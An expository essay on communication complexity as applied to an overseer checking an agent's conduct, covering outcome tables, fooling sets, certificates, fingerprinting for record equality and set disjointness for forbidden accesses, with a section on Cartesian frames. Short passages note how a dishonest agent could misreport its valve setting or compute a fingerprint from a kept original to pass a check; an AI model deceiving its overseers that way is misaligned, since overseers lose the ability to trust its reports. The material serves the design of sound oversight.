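# How much an overseer and an agent must communicate to establish what the agent caused

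## The model: an outcome table split between an overseer and an agent

Communication complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many bits two or more parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds only part of the data. Andrew Yao introduced it in a 1979 paper on distributed computing. In the basic version, Alice holds an input x, Bob holds an input y, and both know a function f and want the value f(x,y). Each may compute as much as they like in private, since only the bits they exchange are counted.

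In oversight, an agent, such as a contractor or a program that runs part of a plant, often acts on someone's behalf and holds the record of what it did. The overseer knows the circumstances in which the agent acted, such as the state of the machinery or what other people were doing. The outcome depends on both the agent's actions and the circumstances, so neither party can work out alone what happened, let alone how much of it the agent caused. One of them has to tell the other something. The overseer could demand the agent's whole record, which is sensible for a small agent. When the record has millions of entries, the overseer would like to know whether a shorter exchange would be enough, and a lower bound from communication complexity can show that no shorter exchange is.

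### The valve and the reservoir

In a small example, an agent sets a valve that lets water into a reservoir, at a setting x between 0 and 3. The overseer reads the reservoir's level y, also between 0 and 3, before the water arrives. The reservoir overflows when x + y is at least 4. Neither the agent nor the overseer can see the other's number.

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
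| x = 0 | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| x = 1 | dry | dry | dry | overflow |
| x = 2 | dry | dry | overflow | overflow |
| x = 3 | dry | overflow | overflow | overflow |

The outcome table has one row for each state the agent may hold and one column for each state the overseer may hold. Each cell contains the outcome that the two states produce together. Both parties have the whole table, but neither knows which cell applies, because the agent knows only the row and the overseer knows only the column.

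The overseer and the agent find the outcome by following a protocol, a rule they agree on in advance for who sends the next bit and how that bit depends on the sender's input and the messages so far. Mackenzie (2026) defines a protocol as a binary tree in *Lossless Hardness Condensation in Deterministic Communication Complexity*. Each inner node belongs to one party and has a function that maps that party's input to 0 or 1. The party sends this bit, which determines the branch to follow, and each leaf gives an outcome. The parties need not take turns, and the number of rounds is unlimited. A protocol is correct if every pair of inputs leads to a leaf with the right outcome. The communication complexity of a question is the depth of the shallowest correct tree, which is the number of bits the best protocol exchanges on its worst input.

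An obvious protocol for the valve takes three bits. The agent sends x in two bits, and the overseer adds y and sends back one bit for "overflow" or "dry". The same scheme works for any yes/no question on a table with 2^k rows and takes k + 1 bits.

Suppose the parties exchange two bits, with each party reporting whether its own number is at least 2. If both numbers are high, the reservoir has overflowed, and if both are low, it has not. But if the valve is high and the level is low, the bits don't determine the outcome, because (3,1) is an overflow and (2,1) is not. This protocol therefore fails, but showing that every two-bit protocol fails requires an argument about the shape of the table.

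### Rectangles

An outsider who has the table and hears the messages, but knows neither input, starts with sixteen possible cells. When x = 2 and y = 3, the outsider learns from the agent's first bit that the row is 2 or 3, and from its second bit that the row is 2. The overseer's bit, "overflow", leaves columns 2 and 3. The outsider never learns the exact level and does not need to, because both remaining cells hold the same outcome.

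At each stage of this run, the possible cells formed a rectangle, meaning all the cells where some set of rows crosses some set of columns. The rows and columns need not be neighbours, so rows 0 and 3 crossed with columns 0 and 2 form a rectangle. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, proves by induction that every protocol behaves this way. Before anyone speaks, the possible cells are the whole table, which is a rectangle. Suppose that after some messages the possible cells are those where a set A of rows crosses a set B of columns. If the agent sends the next bit, that bit depends only on x and on the messages so far. It therefore splits A into the rows on which the agent would send 0 and the rows on which it would send 1, and it leaves B unchanged. The possible cells still form a rectangle after either bit. If the overseer sends the next bit, the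 same reasoning applies with columns in place of rows.

*Hardness for Auctions via Communication Complexity* (Singla, 2022) derives the same property without induction. Suppose the cells (x₁,y₁) and (x₂,y₂) produce exactly the same messages, and consider the mixed cell (x₁,y₂). The agent sends what it sent in the first cell until it receives a different message, and the overseer sends what it sent in the second cell until it receives a different message. Neither can be the first to deviate, so the mixed cell produces the same messages as the other two.

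A protocol that never exchanges more than c bits has at most 2^c leaves, because each bit at most doubles the number of branches. Every cell of the table leads to exactly one leaf, so the leaves divide the table into at most 2^c non-overlapping rectangles. If the protocol is correct, all the cells that lead to one leaf hold that leaf's outcome, so each rectangle is monochromatic, meaning that it contains a single outcome. Therefore, if every division of the table into monochromatic rectangles uses at least t of them, any correct protocol must exchange at least log₂ t bits in the worst case.

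The definition above requires the messages alone to fix the outcome. In *Half-duplex communication complexity with adversary*, Dektiarev and Vereshchagin show that when every cell of the table has an outcome, this is no more demanding than letting each party also use its own input to determine the outcome. The cells still possible when the exchange ends form a rectangle. Within it, the agent's answer depends only on the row and the overseer's only on the column. The two answers agree in every cell, so both must be constant. An auditor can therefore determine what the parties concluded from the table and the transcript.

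The proof fails if some cells have probability zero. In one example, both parties always hold the same n-bit string and must identify it. They need no messages, while an auditor who sees only the transcript needs at least n bits.

The parties can save one bit if only the overseer has to learn whether the reservoir overflowed. The agent sends its two bits and the exchange ends. One bit would not be enough, because the overseer could then announce the result with a second bit, giving a two-bit protocol for the full problem, which the next argument rules out. For a yes/no question, letting the agent remain ignorant never saves more than the one bit needed to announce the answer.

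### Fooling sets

Checking every way to divide a table into monochromatic rectangles is feasible only for the smallest tables, but a fooling set gives a lower bound on the number of rectangles without such a search. A fooling set is a set of cells that all have the same outcome, no two of which can lie in the same monochromatic rectangle. Any rectangle that contains (x₁,y₁) and (x₂,y₂) also contains the crossed cells (x₁,y₂) and (x₂,y₁), so if at least one crossed cell has a different outcome, the rectangle is not monochromatic. When this holds for every pair in a set of s cells, each cell needs its own rectangle, so there are at least s rectangles and the overseer and agent need at least log₂ s bits of communication.

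In the valve table, the cells (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) form a fooling set for overflow. Crossing (1,3) with (2,2) gives (1,2), crossing (1,3) with (3,1) gives (1,1), and crossing (2,2) with (3,1) gives (2,1), all of which are dry. The four cells with x + y = 3, which are (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,0), form a fooling set for the dry outcome. Crossing any two of them gives a cell that combines the larger setting with the larger level, and its sum is at least 4, so it overflows.

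No monochromatic rectangle can contain both an overflow cell and a dry cell, so the table needs at least 3 + 4 = 7 rectangles. Two bits of communication produce at most four rectangles, so three bits are necessary. They are also enough, because the obvious protocol uses only three. That protocol produces exactly seven rectangles, one for the row x = 0 and two for each of the other rows.

The argument scales. Give the valve and the reservoir N = 2^k settings each, numbered from 0, with an overflow when x + y is at least N. The cells with x + y = N form a fooling set of size N − 1, and the cells with x + y = N − 1 form one of size N. That makes 2N − 1 rectangles at least, more than k bits can produce, so the cost is exactly k + 1. With 1,024 settings it is 11 bits. On the worst inputs, then, an agent that reports its whole setting is already doing as well as possible. (The overflow question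 is a comparison in disguise, since it asks whether x is at least N − y, and Roughgarden proves essentially the same bound for comparing two numbers.)

Mehlhorn and Schmidt used linear algebra to prove another lower bound in 1982. If the outcomes are written as 0 and 1, the number of bits the overseer and agent must exchange is at least log₂ of the rank of the resulting matrix. Mackenzie raises this bound by one bit for tables that are not constant. With overflow written as 1, the valve table has rank 3, and 1 + log₂ 3 is about 2.6, so this method also gives a lower bound of three bits. Lovász and Saks conjectured that the number of bits is always at most some fixed power of log₂ of the rank. *Parity Decision Trees of Depth $O(4^d \log\|\widehat f\|_1)$ for Boolean Functions* (2026) still treats this log-rank conjecture as open.

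An overseer with a large, irregular table should not expect a computer to find exactly how much communication the table requires. *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank* (Parnas, 2026) reports that two groups independently proved in 2025 that computing this amount is NP-hard, settling a question Yao asked in 1979. Finding the largest fooling set is also NP-hard. The bounds are useful mainly for tables with enough structure that someone can spot a fooling set by eye, as with the diagonals of the valve table.

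### Checking an answer instead of finding it

So far the parties have had to discover the outcome. Checking an outcome that somebody else asserts may take less communication. For example, suppose an engineer can see both the valve and the reservoir and wants to convince the two parties that there was an overflow. The engineer announces a number t, either 1, 2 or 3, and claims that x is at least t and y is at least 4 − t. The agent checks the claim about x and the overseer checks the claim about y. If both accept, x + y must be at least 4. Whenever there was an overflow, the engineer can announce t = x and both will accept. Two bits are enough to communicate t.

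Such a message is called a certificate. It comes from someone who knows everything, and each party checks it against its own input. A scheme of certificates is sound if some certificate passes both checks whenever the outcome is the claimed one, and every certificate fails at least one check whenever it is not. The verification cost of an outcome, which the literature calls its nondeterministic communication complexity, is the smallest certificate length, in bits, that a sound scheme can achieve.

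Certificates also correspond to rectangles. The agent accepts a given certificate on some set of rows and the overseer on some set of columns, so both accept exactly on a rectangle, which soundness makes monochromatic. Unlike a protocol's rectangles, these may overlap. For example, the cell (3,3) passes with t = 1, 2 or 3. Parnas records that the verification cost is log₂ of the smallest number of these rectangles that cover the outcome's cells, rounded up. Fooling sets give lower bounds on covers as they do on partitions, so overflow needs three certificates, or two bits. The dry outcome needs four (x at most t and y at most 3 − t, for t from 0 to 3), which is also two bits.

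Verifying an answer never takes more communication than finding it. A complete transcript of a correct protocol can serve as a certificate, since each party can check that it would have sent the bits attributed to it. Finding an answer can take far more communication than verifying it, for one of the two answers. For example, the place where two long records differ is a short certificate that they differ, but there is no comparably short certificate that two records agree.

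If both answers have short certificates, the outcome also has a fairly short protocol. When certificates for "yes" take N₁ bits and certificates for "no" take N₀ bits, the communication cost is at most (N₀ + 1)(N₁ + 2), or roughly the product of the two. Parnas credits the theorems that connect these quantities to Yao, to Aho, Ullman and Yannakakis, and to later work by Yannakakis. The proof shows how two parties can search for an answer when no engineer is there to give them one.

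A rectangle of "yes" cells and a rectangle of "no" cells cannot share both a row and a column, because the cell where these cross would have to hold both outcomes. The parties keep a list of the "no" rectangles that could still contain the true cell, starting with at most 2^N₀ entries. In each round, the agent looks for a "yes" rectangle that contains its own row and shares rows with at most half of the rectangles on the list. If there is one, the agent names it, and both parties strike every "no" rectangle that shares no row with it. This never strikes a "no" rectangle that contains the true cell, because both that rectangle and the named one contain the agent's row. If the agent finds no suitable rectangle, it says so with one bit, and the overseer tries the same search with columns.

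The search ends with the answer "yes" if the list is empty, because then no "no" rectangle contains the true cell. It ends with the answer "no" if neither party can find a suitable rectangle. If the true cell were a "yes" in this second case, it would lie in some "yes" rectangle, and each entry on the list would share either no rows or no columns with that rectangle. The rectangle would then share rows with at most half of the list or columns with at most half of the list, so one of the parties would have found it. Every successful round halves the list, so there are at most N₀ + 1 of them, each using N₁ bits plus up to two bits of signalling.

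This protocol is inefficient for the valve. It can use up to 12 bits by the formula, and it uses 9 on the inputs x = 2 and y = 1. The agent names the overflow rectangle for t = 2, which removes two of the four dry rectangles. The overseer names the one for t = 3, which removes another. Both are then out of candidates and conclude that the reservoir is dry. The method helps only when certificates are very short compared with the inputs.

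Roughgarden describes a problem in which taking turns reduces the communication needed. Two parties know the same network of n points. One holds a set of points that are all linked to each other, the other holds a set with no links between its points, and they want to know whether the sets share a point. (They can share at most one.) If only one party sends messages, the communication needed grows in proportion to n. If they take turns naming a well-chosen point, each round that doesn't settle the question halves the part of the network they still have to consider, and the total communication grows only as the square of log n. An overseer who reads a report without asking questions misses this kind of reduction.

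### Where counting rectangles falls short

The number of rectangles gives a lower bound on the cost, and it is tempting to treat it as the cost itself. It is not always, because a protocol cannot cut the table in any way it likes. Its first informative bit must divide all the rows into two groups, or all the columns. Consider this table with five outcomes:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B |
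| 2 | D | E | B |
| 3 | D | C | C |

The table splits into five monochromatic rectangles, arranged like a pinwheel. No protocol produces this partition, because any division of the rows cuts through B or D, and any division of the columns cuts through A or C. This does not increase the communication needed here, since five rectangles already require three bits and three bits are enough.

Dektiarev and Vereshchagin found a table where the loss adds a whole bit. They were studying walkie-talkie channels, on which both parties may press the button at once and lose both messages, and needed a table that requires more bits on an ordinary channel than on one of these. Their table requires six bits on an ordinary channel, even though it splits into 30 monochromatic rectangles, which is fewer than 2⁵, so counting alone would allow five.

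The proof picks out 25 separate rectangles in the table, placed so that taking one cell from each always gives a fooling set. Suppose the agent speaks first, and its bit divides the rows into two groups. If the first group includes rows from at least 17 of these rectangles, it contains a fooling set of at least 17 cells, which is too many for four more bits. If it includes rows from 16 or fewer, at least nine rectangles lie entirely in the second group. The table is built so that any nine of the rectangles share rows with more than 16 of the 25, so the second group also contains a fooling set of at least 17 cells. Either way, one of the groups needs five more bits. The same is true if the overseer speaks first and divides the columns.

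Parnas reports a theorem that the overseer and agent never need to exchange more than about (log₂ r)² bits, where r is the number of rectangles into which the "yes" cells split. Göös, Pitassi and Watson showed that some tables come close to this limit. Counting rectangles therefore gives the overseer a firm lower bound on the communication needed, but the overseer should allow for the true amount being well above it.

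### The same table in agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical definitions of agency, use the same table for a different purpose. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced Cartesian frames in 2020. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that maps each option a and state e to a world a·e in W. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes this as a generalised decision matrix. It is an outcome table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. The overseer corresponds to someone who can see the environment.

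The theory in Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* is about what an agent could bring about, not what it wants or actually does. It does not include communication. Its basic notion is a kind of power over sets of worlds. An agent can ensure a set S if it has some option a for which a·e lies in S for every e, which means that one whole row of the table lies inside S. It can prevent S if some row lies wholly outside S, and it controls S if it can do both.

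The valve agent can ensure that the reservoir stays dry, because every cell in the row x = 0 is dry. It cannot ensure an overflow, because every row has a dry cell in the column y = 0. It can therefore prevent overflow but does not control it. Garrabrant gives a similar example in which a meteor may strike before the agent is born. The meteor adds a column in which the agent's options make no difference to the outcome, so the agent controls nothing.

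The row can be read as something the agent knows. This is an interpretation of the formalism, not a theorem in it, but it needs no change to the table. If the agent's actual row lies wholly inside S, the agent knows that the outcome is in S without hearing from the overseer, though the overseer still has to be told which row it is. For example, an agent that left the valve at 0 knows the reservoir stayed dry, while an agent at any other setting has to ask. "Can ensure" refers to some row, which may not be the one the agent chose, so the valve agent could have guaranteed a dry reservoir even on a day when it flooded the reservoir.

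Garrabrant calls S observable if the agent can make its conduct depend on whether S holds, meaning that for any two options there is a third that matches one of them inside S and the other outside. A lemma in the slides *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) states that if S is observable, every column lies either wholly inside S or wholly outside it. The overseer can then tell whether S holds without communicating with the agent. The agent also made no difference to S, since moving to another row never changes whether S holds. The lemma also implies Garrabrant's theorem that nothing is both observable and controllable, as long as the environment has at least one state.

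Researchers in both literatures also ignore duplicate rows and columns. Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows that have the same outcome in every column as one option, and do the same for columns. Mackenzie removes the same duplicates and shows that this does not change the communication cost.

The effect can be large. Suppose the valve runs on a program that reads the level and picks a setting, and that the agent knows the program but not the reading. There are 4⁴ = 256 such programs, so naming one takes eight bits. But an empty reservoir never overflows, and at each of the other three levels a program either causes an overflow or does not, so there are only eight different rows. The overseer can send the level in two bits and the agent can reply in one, so three bits are enough. Three are also necessary, because four of the eight rows make up the original valve table, which already requires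 three.

The amount of communication required also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Garrabrant and colleagues define a formal operation for passing from a fine description of the world to a coarser one by merging several worlds into one. If the overseer wants the exact total x + y instead of a yes or no, no two cells in the same row or column hold the same total, so every monochromatic rectangle is a single cell. There are 16 such rectangles, and the communication required rises from three bits to four, at which point each party has told the other its entire input.

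### What the bounds assume

The bounds above rest on six assumptions, and it is not hard to find a real overseer who breaks each of them.

The model's most obvious assumption is that the agent is honest. Roughgarden's two parties cooperate fully, and nothing in the three-bit protocol prevents an agent that opened the valve to 3 from sending the bits for 0. A lower bound still holds if the agent can lie, since an overseer who must also guard against lies needs at least as much communication, but a protocol that meets the bound may then be useless.

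Both parties must also know f. In the example, both have the table and can add. An overseer who does not know how the valve setting and the level combine has a different problem, and would have to learn the table before interpreting any message about a row.

The model also treats the split of the data as fixed, although much practical oversight consists of changing it through logs, sensors and access rights. If the overseer installs a sensor on the valve, for example, the overseer has x and needs nothing from the agent.

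The cost is measured on the worst inputs, which may be rare. Suppose the agent leaves the valve at 0 nine days out of ten. A protocol that opens with one bit for "the valve was at 0" finishes immediately on those days. On the others it can take four bits, one more than the best protocol needs, but it averages at most 1.3 bits a day. Mackenzie's main result gives some idea of how concentrated the hard cases are. Every yes/no table of cost c ≥ 4, however large, contains a part with 2^(c−2) rows and 2^(c−2) columns that has about a third of the full table's cost, apart from a small correction. If the agent's ordinary conduct stays outside that part, the bound for the whole table may be a poor guide to how many bits an ordinary day requires.

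The answers must be exact. An overseer who can tolerate a small chance of error may instead use a randomised protocol, in which the parties also draw on random bits. This greatly reduces the communication needed for some questions, such as whether two records are identical, but barely reduces it for others, such as whether an agent touched anything on a forbidden list.

Finally, the model counts only the bits the overseer and agent exchange. It leaves out the time needed to read a message, the secrets a message reveals, and the computation needed to decide what to send. Because computation is left out, the lower bounds hold even for parties with unlimited computing power, so they do not depend on any conjecture about which problems are hard to compute.

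## Checking that two records are identical

Suppose an overseer gives an agent an n-bit record, keeps a copy, and later wants to check whether the two still match. Let x be the agent's copy and y the overseer's. The outcome is "same" if x = y and "different" otherwise. Computer scientists call this the equality function. Its outcome table has 2^n rows and 2^n columns, with "same" on the diagonal and "different" everywhere else.

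### The price of certainty

The 2^n diagonal cells form a fooling set, because a rectangle containing both (x,x) and (x′,x′) would also contain (x,x′), where the answer is "different". Each diagonal cell therefore needs its own rectangle, and the cells off the diagonal need at least one more, so a protocol that never errs needs at least n + 1 bits. The agent can meet that bound by sending its whole record and receiving a one-bit reply. For a one-gigabyte file, they would exchange 8 billion bits plus one.

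Singla points out that if a protocol uses fewer than n bits, some pair of different records produces the same messages as a matching pair, so the overseer accepts an altered record. Any fixed checksum shorter than the record has this defect, and so does any fixed scheme of spot checks.

An engineer who has seen both records can certify that they are different by naming a position where they differ and the agent's bit there. Bun (2019), in *Fooling Sets, Rank, and Covers*, counts 2n such certificates for n-bit records, so each takes 1 + log₂ n bits.

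The engineer can do slightly better. Hoyrup (2026), in *A note on the nondeterministic communication complexity of equality*, gives the exact minimum, which he credits to a 1970 paper by Joel Spencer. The parties assign each possible record a different string of m bits, half of them ones (rounding down). Two different strings with equally many ones must have a position where the agent's string has a 1 and the overseer's has a 0, so naming that position is enough to show that the records differ. The minimum number of certificates is the smallest m for which there are at least 2^n such strings. Records of 8 bits need 11 certificates instead of 16. For the gigabyte file, the certificate shrinks from 34 bits to 33.

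Fooling sets are nearly useless for proving that a difference needs this many bits, because, as Hoyrup notes, the largest one among the "different" cells has only three members. He proves the lower bound by turning certificates of difference into a certificate of sameness. Suppose k certificates cover every possible difference. When the records are identical, at least one party rejects each certificate, so a k-bit list of who rejects which one proves that the records are the same. A certificate of sameness needs n bits, because each diagonal cell needs its own rectangle. So k is at least n, and naming one of the k certificates takes at least log₂ n bits.

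An engineer who finds an alteration in the gigabyte file can therefore prove it to both parties with 33 bits, but proving that the file is unaltered takes at least as many bits as the file contains.

### A fingerprint from one random point

An overseer who accepts a small, known chance of missing an alteration needs far less communication with the agent. The two compare short fingerprints of their records, and one good way to make a fingerprint is to treat the record as a polynomial.

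They cut the record into m blocks and read each block as a whole number. They also agree on a prime p larger than any block, and do all their arithmetic modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. If the agent's blocks are a₁ to a_m, its record defines the polynomial

A(r) = a₁ + a₂r + a₃r² + … + a_m r^(m−1),

and the overseer's record defines B(r) in the same way. The agent picks a point r at random from 0 to p − 1, computes A(r), and sends both numbers. The overseer computes B(r) and answers "same" if the two values agree.

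If the records are identical, the values agree at every point, so a mismatch proves that the records differ. If they differ, A − B is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1 with at least one non-zero coefficient, so modulo the prime p it is zero at no more than m − 1 points. The chance that the agent picks one of these points as r, and the overseer misses the alteration, is at most (m − 1)/p. This holds for every pair of different records, provided the choice of r doesn't depend on either of them.

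For example, take p = 17, with blocks 3, 1, 4 for the agent and 1, 4, 3 for the overseer. At r = 5, the agent gets 3 + 5 + 100 = 108, which has remainder 6 when divided by 17, and the overseer gets 1 + 20 + 75 = 96, which has remainder 11. The remainders differ, so the overseer detects that the records differ. Subtracting the polynomials gives r² − 3r + 2, or (r − 1)(r − 2), so the overseer would have missed the difference only at r = 1 or r = 2. The chance of a miss is 2/17, or about 12%.

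A larger prime makes the chance of missing an alteration negligible. The gigabyte file has 125 million blocks of 64 bits, and a suitable prime lies just above 2^64. The message is one point and one value, about 128 bits in all, and the chance of a miss is at most 125 million divided by 2^64, or about 7 in 10^12. An overseer who made a million such checks a day, all on altered files, would expect to miss at most about one alteration every 400 years. Adding a second random point squares this bound and doubles the message. Each party still has to read its whole gigabyte and do about 125 million multiplications per point.

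### Private and shared random bits

In the polynomial protocol, the agent draws the random point privately, so it has to send the point along with the polynomial's value there. With one-bit blocks and a prime of about n², the point and the value take about 2 log₂ n bits each, and the error is below 1/n. The number of bits sent therefore grows as log n, and Roughgarden notes that no protocol with private random bits can beat that rate.

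If both parties can see the same random bits, the number of bits they must exchange for a fixed error probability does not depend on n, the length of the records. Roughgarden gives a protocol that uses a shared random string of n bits. The agent counts the positions where both the string and its record have a 1, and reports whether the count is odd or even. The overseer does the same with the reference copy and compares the two results.

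Identical records always give the same parity. If the records differ, consider one position where they differ, and suppose every random bit except the one at that position is known. If the remaining bit is 0, it changes neither parity, and if it is 1, it flips exactly one of them. The parities therefore disagree for exactly one of the bit's two values, so the overseer detects the alteration with probability one half. With k independent random strings, the agent sends k bits and the overseer misses the alteration with probability 1 in 2^k, regardless of the record's length.

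For the gigabyte file, 37 parity bits give the same error probability as the polynomial, 7 in 10^12. But they require 37 random strings, each as long as the file, which is 37 gigabytes of shared random bits. These bits don't count as communication in the model, though an overseer would still have to get them.

*Private vs. Common Random Bits in Communication Complexity* (Newman, 1991) showed that the parties can do without shared random bits if they exchange on the order of log n extra bits. The proof, as Roughgarden presents it, starts with a protocol that is right at least two thirds of the time and draws t random strings for it. For any one pair of records, the chance that fewer than 60% of these strings lead to the right answer shrinks exponentially in t. There are 2^(2n) pairs, so if t is a large enough multiple of n, some list of t strings works for all of them. The parties agree on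 such a list in advance. The agent then picks an entry at random and sends its number, which takes about log₂ t bits, and a few repetitions bring the error back down. The proof shows that a good list exists but doesn't give a way to find one. For equality, the polynomial provides an explicit alternative, with the p points serving as the list.

### Why the rectangle argument allows this

Fixing the random bits in advance turns a randomised protocol into an ordinary one, which divides the table into rectangles as before. The lower bound of n + 1 bits applies only if every rectangle is monochromatic, and here they are not. Each fixed choice of random bits gives a protocol that is wrong somewhere. The parity protocol shows this even for two-bit records, which can differ in three ways:

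| Records differ in | string 00 | string 01 | string 10 | string 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last bit only | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| first bit only | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| both bits | missed | caught | caught | missed |

No single string gives a correct protocol, because every column contains a miss. But a random string detects any given difference between the records half the time, because only two of the four entries in each row are misses. The polynomial works the same way on a larger scale. At any one point, a huge number of different gigabyte files share each value, but any two different files agree at fewer than 125 million of the roughly 2^64 points.

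A fooling set also gives a lower bound for protocols that err, but a weaker one. Moran, Sinha and Yehudayoff (2014), in *Fooling Pairs in Randomized Communication Complexity*, studied protocols with private random bits and error at most ε. Two cells of a fooling set, which can never produce the same messages in an exact protocol, sometimes can when errors are allowed, but their probability distributions over messages must be at least 1 − 2√ε apart, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Far more distributions fit into a given number of bits if they may overlap slightly. The fooling set of 2^n cells, which forces n bits when ε = 0, therefore forces only about log(n/ε) bits when errors are allowed, up to a constant factor. The polynomial fingerprint achieves this bound.

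Random bits can still reduce communication for an overseer who insists on never being wrong, but only when the records differ. Brody, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying Equality With Limited Interaction*, counted the average number of bits in protocols that always give the right answer. The agent first sends a fingerprint of about log₂ n bits. A mismatch proves that the records differ, and after a match the overseer sends the entire reference copy for the agent to compare. If the gigabyte files differ, this averages about 34 bits, and a third message can reduce the average to about eight. If they are identical, the average is at least n bits, however many messages the parties exchange. This is awkward for oversight because, if most agents leave their records alone, most checks will need at least n bits on average.

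The saving depends on accepting some risk of passing an altered record. With a risk of ε and no false alarms, about log₂(1/ε) bits are enough, up to a maximum of n, and Brody and colleagues show that little improvement is possible. Each further bit halves the risk, which reaches zero only when the agent has in effect sent the whole record. Tolerating false alarms instead helps little, because the problem remains hard even for a protocol that recognises identical records only one time in a thousand.

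### What a fingerprint leaves open

A mismatch shows that the copies differ and little else. A changed timestamp and a deleted month of entries both appear as two unequal numbers, and the gap between the numbers doesn't indicate the size of the alteration. Small alterations are no harder to catch than large ones, since if only one block has changed, A − B has a single term, which can be zero only at r = 0. To judge whether the difference matters, the overseer has to see what changed.

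Finding where the records differ takes more messages, but not many. The parties compare fingerprints of the first halves of their records. If the fingerprints differ, they repeat the process within the first halves. Otherwise, they search the second halves. In a record of 125 million blocks, they can find one altered block in 27 rounds by exchanging about 3,500 bits. If the agent has altered many blocks, listing them all takes correspondingly longer.

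The same search can find which of two numbers is larger, because the first bit where they differ decides it. The overflow question for the valve and reservoir was such a comparison and needed k + 1 bits of communication for k-bit settings. If a small error is allowed, a refined version of the search needs only on the order of log k bits, and the bound of Moran and colleagues shows that no protocol using private random bits can do better.

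Many, but not all, of the questions that take little communication with random bits reduce to a few equality checks, which an overseer could do with one fingerprinting tool. *Equality is Far Weaker than Constant-Cost Communication* (2025) describes a question about n-bit inputs that takes a constant number of bits with shared randomness, yet requires a number of exact equality checks that grows as a power of n. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) gives a geometric example, in which one party holds a point in the plane, the other holds a line, and they must determine whether the point lies on the line. For a suitable arrangement of points and lines, the communication needed is again constant with shared randomness, but grows in proportion to n if the protocol uses randomness only to test equality.

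A mismatch also doesn't show that the agent changed the file, because a failing disk or another user with access could have caused the same mismatch.

A match is reassuring only if the agent computed the fingerprint from the copy it uses. An agent that altered its working copy but kept the original can compute A(r) from the original, and the values will still match.

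## Checking that an agent touched nothing forbidden

An agent with wide access to a system knows which items it touched, such as the files it opened or the accounts it changed. The overseer knows which items were forbidden and wants to find out whether the agent touched any of them. Suppose there are n items. The agent's input x is a string of n bits, with a 1 for every item the agent touched. The overseer's input y is a string of n bits, with a 1 for every forbidden item. The outcome is "violation" if some item has a 1 in both inputs and "clean" otherwise. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness, because a clean outcome means that the set of touched items and the set of forbidden items have no member in common.

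With two items, the outcome table has four rows and four columns:

| Agent touched | 1 and 2 forbidden | only 2 forbidden | only 1 forbidden | none forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | clean | clean | clean | clean |
| only 1 | violation | clean | violation | clean |
| only 2 | violation | violation | clean | clean |
| 1 and 2 | violation | violation | violation | clean |

The cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are all clean, because the forbidden items in each are exactly the ones the agent didn't touch. Singla shows that these cells form a fooling set for any n. If X and Y are different sets of items, a cell where the agent touches X and the complement of Y is forbidden is clean only if X lies inside Y. Swapping X and Y gives a cell that is clean only if Y lies inside X. Since X and Y differ, the two conditions can't both hold, so at least one of these two cells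 is a violation.

There are 2^n such cells, as many as in the fooling set for two n-bit records, so a protocol that never errs also needs at least n + 1 bits here. The agent can do no better than send the whole list. With a million items, the overseer and the agent exchange 1,000,001 bits.

### Proving a violation and proving compliance

An engineer who has seen the list of touched items and the list of forbidden items can prove a violation by naming one item that appears on both. The agent confirms that it touched the item, and the overseer confirms that the item was forbidden. Naming one item out of a million takes 20 bits. No shorter certificate works for every violation. With n items, there are n cases in which the agent touched exactly one item and that item is the only forbidden one. These cases form a fooling set, because combining the touched list from one with the forbidden list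 from another gives a case with no violation, so each needs its own certificate.

To prove compliance, the engineer can send a set Z that contains everything the agent touched and nothing forbidden. The agent checks that Z includes everything it touched, and the overseer checks that Z contains no forbidden items. Describing Z takes one bit per item, and the fooling set of 2^n clean cells shows that no certificate scheme can use fewer bits. For a million items, a proof of compliance is 50,000 times as long as a proof of a violation.

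*The Communication Complexity of Number-In-Hand Set Disjointness with No Promise* (Braverman and Oshman, 2015) gives the intuition for any number of parties. To be convinced that their sets have no common member, the parties must find, for each item, someone who does not have it. Establishing that an agent touched nothing forbidden therefore depends on all n items, even though a single item can establish a violation.

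The same asymmetry appears in the theory of computation. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Whether those answers can also be found quickly is the open problem of P versus NP. *The Landscape of Communication Complexity Classes* (Göös, Pitassi and Watson, 2015) describes "do these two sets intersect?" as the standard hardest problem in the communication version of NP, comparable to satisfiability in NP itself. The gap has been proved for communication, where a proof of intersection takes about log₂ n bits and finding the answer without error takes n + 1.

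### Why random bits save so little

Random fingerprints reduced the comparison of two gigabyte files to about 128 bits, but random spot checks save little communication here if the agent touched very few forbidden items. In a spot check, the parties use shared random bits to pick some items, and the agent reports whether it touched each one. If the agent touched 10,000 forbidden items out of a million, 460 spot checks catch at least one of them 99% of the time. If it touched only one, the parties must check 990,000 items for the same chance of catching it.

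Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that even a randomised protocol allowed to err a third of the time in either direction needs a number of bits that grows in proportion to n on the worst inputs. Razborov published a simpler proof the same year. Roughgarden considers this lower bound the one result to remember from the field, because many others follow from it, including one on finding a good allocation of the items in an auction.

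*Disjointness Lower Bound* (Bun, 2019) presents a later proof by Bar-Yossef, Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar that measures information instead of counting rectangles. The information in an exchange is the number of bits by which the messages reduce an outsider's uncertainty about the two inputs. Messages totalling c bits cannot convey more than c bits of information, so a lower bound on information is also a lower bound on communication.

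The proof measures this information on inputs that contain no violations. For each item, a coin toss picks one party, whose entry is set to 0. The other party's entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outsider sees the coin tosses but not the entries. Given the tosses, the items are independent, so the information the messages convey about the whole input is at least the sum of what they convey about each item.

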